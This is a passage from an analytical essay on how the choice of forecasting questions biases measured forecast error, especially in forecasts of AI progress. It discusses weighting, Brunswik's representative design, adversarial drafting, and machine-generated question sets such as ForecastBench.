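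On these 750 questions, every model's forecasts were too low on average. The mean score was 0.141, and 29% of it was squared bias, the error that comes from the gap between the average forecast and the average true probability. The researchers then weighted each question by the number of candidates of the same kind, band and turn, divided by the number selected. This cut the share of squared bias to 21%, and the typical gap between the average forecast and the average true probability shrank from about 20 percentage points to about 17. The weights also lowered the average true probability from 50.1% to 46.2%, closer to the models' low forecasts, which probably explains much of the change. The even draw had made the models look more biased than they were on the full set of candidates.

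Other results hardly changed. The mean score went from 0.141 to 0.143, and the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. If the same is true of AI questions, an uneven choice of questions will distort estimates of directional error more than comparisons between forecasters.

Choosing questions so that their probabilities are evenly spread can penalize good forecasters. Lee and colleagues show this with a simple case in which the report gives no information about individual events. Suppose the candidate questions have an average probability of 30%, so the best forecast for each is 30%. If the researchers pick questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a forecaster who always says 30% has an expected score of 1/12 + (0.3 − 0.5)², or 0.123. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.083, which is better. The first forecaster does worse because the researchers used the true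 probabilities to choose the questions.

The weights also don't correct for a larger selection. The researchers put events with probabilities of 5% or less in a separate "tail" set, and weighting the mid-range questions doesn't bring those events back. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 100 events, of which 60 have a true probability of 2% and 40 have one of 22%. The forecasts are right on average, but the forecaster will seem 8 points too high on the tail set and 12 points too low on the mid-range set. The real models were likewise all too low on the mid-range set and too high on the tail set, where their average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34% and the true average was 2%. Any forecaster who doesn't know the true probabilities exactly would show some of this pattern.

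Analysts of the AI record make a similar split whenever they select cases by outcome. If they include only benchmarks that AI systems have mastered, they can weight those by subject or year, but weighting cannot add back the benchmarks where progress stalled.

The weights can even change the direction of a result. Lee and colleagues compared asking the models one question at a time with asking dozens in a single prompt, using the mid-range set, the tail set and 50 near-certain events. The longer prompts improved the mean score from 0.138 to 0.135 when every question counted equally, but worsened it from 0.186 to 0.207 when each of the three sets counted equally. Neither average represents the full pool of candidate questions.

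### Drawing from a list fixed in advance

Drawing questions at random from the start makes most of these repairs unnecessary. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued for this in the 1940s, complaining that his colleagues sampled people carefully but chose tasks as they pleased. Dhami and colleagues describe his attempt to sample tasks as well. For four weeks, an experimenter periodically followed a student through her day, stopped her at random moments and asked her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at. This produced 180 judgments of ordinary objects at the distances from which she saw them in daily life.

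Brunswik called this approach representative design. He preferred to draw situations at random from a defined population. Researchers could in theory also cover the whole population. Another option was to fill quotas for each type of situation, but he considered this a primitive substitute.

For AI, the population could be every benchmark released in a given year. The organisers would fix the list before anyone made a forecast, draw 40 benchmarks at random, and ask the same question about each, such as the highest score that any system will reach within twelve months. Nobody has to choose a threshold when the question asks for a number on a fixed date. If the organisers preferred date questions, they would have to wait for every deadline to pass before scoring, as Lehmann recommends. Developers would ignore many of the 40 benchmarks, so the organisers would need a budget to run the tests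 themselves. Replacing the ignored benchmarks with popular ones would bring back the selection that the draw was meant to remove.

Drawing questions from a list of occupational tasks would come closer to what people want to know about transformative AI. For each task drawn, such as "reconcile a shop's daily takings" or "replace a cracked window", judges would decide whether any AI system could do it to a competent standard by the deadline. This would take far more work than reading scores from leaderboards, and the judges might disagree.

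The organisers can give developments different chances of being drawn, as long as they record those chances. In the invented example, they could draw 40 developments of each type, then weight each benchmark result by 5, each adoption question by 12.5 and each physical task by 7.5. These 120 questions would give about as much precision as 105 equally weighted ones, a much smaller loss than in the existing record, where 100 questions gave as much as 45.

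The main drawback of a random draw is that many of the questions will be trivial. Most benchmarks are obscure, and few people would change a decision because of a forecast about one of them. Dhami and colleagues quote a 1969 proposal by the psychologist Mats Björkman to bias samples towards whatever matters most for people's adaptation to the real world. They object that this proposal seems to dilute Brunswik's idea.

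For AI questions, the two aims are easier to reconcile. Organisers could draw tasks with probability proportional to the wages employers pay for them. A task that accounts for 0.2% of all wages would then be ten times as likely to be drawn as one at 0.02%, and the plain average of the errors would estimate the average error weighted by wages. Wages are a debatable measure of importance, but anyone can see the choice and dispute it.

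### Who chooses the list

A random draw removes the drafter's influence over individual questions, but somebody still has to decide what goes on the list they are drawn from. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, found that this decision can create or remove a bias by itself. Students in Salzburg judged which of two American cities had more inhabitants. Ten students got random pairs of cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and ten got random pairs of cities with more than 400,000.

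| List | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities over 200,000 | 70.7% | 72.3% | −1.6 points |
| Cities over 400,000 | 73.6% | 61.5% | 12.1 points |

Both draws were random, but one suggests that people judge their own knowledge well and the other that they are badly overconfident. When students recognized only one of the two cities, they could guess that it was the larger, which was right 77% of the time on the longer list but only 69% on the shorter one. The students also recognized more of the big cities, which probably made them more confident where this guess was less reliable. Each group had only ten students, but another forty showed the same pattern on pairs that the researchers had put together deliberately.

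An AI list could have the same problem. "All benchmarks released in 2026" and "all benchmarks that leading laboratories cited when they launched a model in 2026" are both objective lists. The second would probably show faster progress, because laboratories choose which results to cite. Organisers could reduce the risk by drawing from both lists and reporting the results separately.

Another safeguard is to have people with opposed expectations draft the questions. Suppose an optimist about AI progress and a sceptic each write 50 questions on which they think the crowd is wrong. If the crowd underestimates progress on the optimist's questions and overestimates it on the sceptic's, the average over all 100 means little, because it depends on how many questions each person wrote. The gap between the two sets shows how much a drafter's outlook can change the measured error. If the crowd underestimates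 progress on both sets, the case that it underestimates AI is much stronger, since the sceptic was looking for examples of the opposite.

Adversarial drafting can also make the questions less relevant. The two drafters will write about whatever they disagree on and skip what they both take for granted, which may be where the largest surprises occur. They could also compete to find obscure questions that the crowd forecasts badly. The interviewers in the conditional-trees study spoke mostly to experts who were worried about extinction, and interviewing a matching group of unworried experts would have been a useful check on the choice of topics.

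### Publishing the rejected questions

Analysts could estimate some of the missing selection chances if editors published the questions they turned down. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a system that publishes its rejected questions. AI agents read papers and other texts on subjects such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and the automation of AI research, and draft questions about them. The system cut more than 300 drafts to 16. For the cybersecurity paper, it cut 75 drafts to 15, then to 5, then to 3.

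Automating the editor's job preserves many of the editor's preferences. The system first scores drafts on whether the outcome is uncertain, whether public data can settle it and whether forecasting it takes real effort, much the same qualities that human editors prefer. A second score gives a quarter of its weight to importance and a quarter to how little existing research covers the question. It also gives sudden events more points than gradual changes. Other agents then check the surviving questions for conceptual mistakes and unusual cases that would make the answer unclear. This adversarial review tests the questions' wording but doesn't set optimists against sceptics.

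Hillebrandt publishes drafts rejected at the early stages, along with their quality scores, which most human editors don't do. Anyone can therefore count how many drafts of each type survived. Researchers could estimate the bias that editing adds more directly by picking 50 rejected drafts at random, putting them to forecasters and comparing the errors with those on the accepted questions. This estimate would miss drafts that no public data can settle and questions that nobody thought of. The forecasters would also have to spend time on questions that an editor had already judged weaker.

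### Questions written by machines

Automatic drafting can produce thousands of questions with little effort, so organisers have less need to ration them. The evidence on quality is fairly good. Bosse and colleagues generated questions from about 2,000 news articles and from one text for every company in the S&P 500 share index, which gave complete coverage of a fixed list. Their system discarded nearly nine tenths of its drafts, and expert forecasters rated 149 of the questions that remained. They accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or otherwise uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or flawed.

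The answers were 70.6% No and 29.1% Yes, with a few annulments. This is close to the historical share on Metaculus, but sets with similar shares can contain different kinds of questions. Many of the machine-written questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer was almost always No. The AI models that forecast the full set gave Yes an average probability of 37% to 42%, well above the 29.1% that resolved Yes. The gap could come from a general tendency to overestimate change or from overestimating how fast institutions move, and a set with fewer announced plans would help to tell which.

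Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions before the outcomes were known. Researchers who don't want to wait for outcomes instead write questions from articles about events that have already happened, which introduces new biases. Paleka and colleagues quote one such question, which asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question's existence reveals the answer. They judge that more than 90% of the questions in the data set it came from are too specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective.

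They also trained a small language model from 2021 on a data set of this kind, without giving it any news. It answered up to 80% of the four-choice questions correctly, where guessing would get 25%. When the researchers generated new questions with a newer model and better instructions, the figure fell to 55%, still far too high for a model with no information about the events. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where guessing would get 50%, it answered only 55% correctly.

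News articles written after the fact also leave out things that have disappeared. If an AI company closes in January, journalists will write little about it later in the year, so a generator will produce few questions about its autumn revenue. Forecasters could reasonably have been asked about that revenue a year earlier, and most would have overestimated it. A record without such questions exaggerates how far people underestimate the industry.

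*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes drawing up to three questions from each article in fixed monthly snapshots of the world's news. These dated archives avoid articles that publishers have updated since the original date, but journalists still choose the subject matter.

Generators that use data series don't depend on what journalists find interesting, but they produce narrow sets of questions. ForecastBench, which tests AI forecasters on real events, takes many of its questions from public databases. By Paleka and colleagues' count, 3,220 of its 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed just two templates. Only 259 were about science and technology. The share of Yes answers also depends heavily on the source. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the data-series questions ask whether a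 quantity will be higher or lower than on the day of the forecast. In the paper's sample of ForecastBench questions from prediction platforms, only 11% of Polymarket questions and 18% of Manifold questions resolved Yes.

A template that asks whether a value will be higher or lower would work badly for many AI series. The record score on a benchmark can't fall, so it is often trivial to predict whether it will rise within a year, but not how far. Organisers could draw benchmarks or tasks at random from a fixed list and have a system write one numeric question about each. They would have to avoid filtering out uninteresting questions, because each filter would again change the chances of selection.

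### A small random sample as a check

To measure the bias, organisers could still choose most questions for their importance and add a small random sample from a fixed list. In the invented example, comparing the usual 100 questions with 40 drawn at random would reveal the 1.6-year gap. If the errors were independent, the 95% margin of error on that gap would be only about half a year.

Surprises that affect all the questions distort this comparison less than they distort either average alone. If a new training method brings every development forward by a year, both averages move by a year and the difference between them stays the same. A surprise that affects only benchmarks would still widen the gap, so organisers would need to repeat the exercise over several years before treating the difference as permanent. Forecasters would have to answer 40 rather dull questions each time, so the organisers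 might have to pay them.
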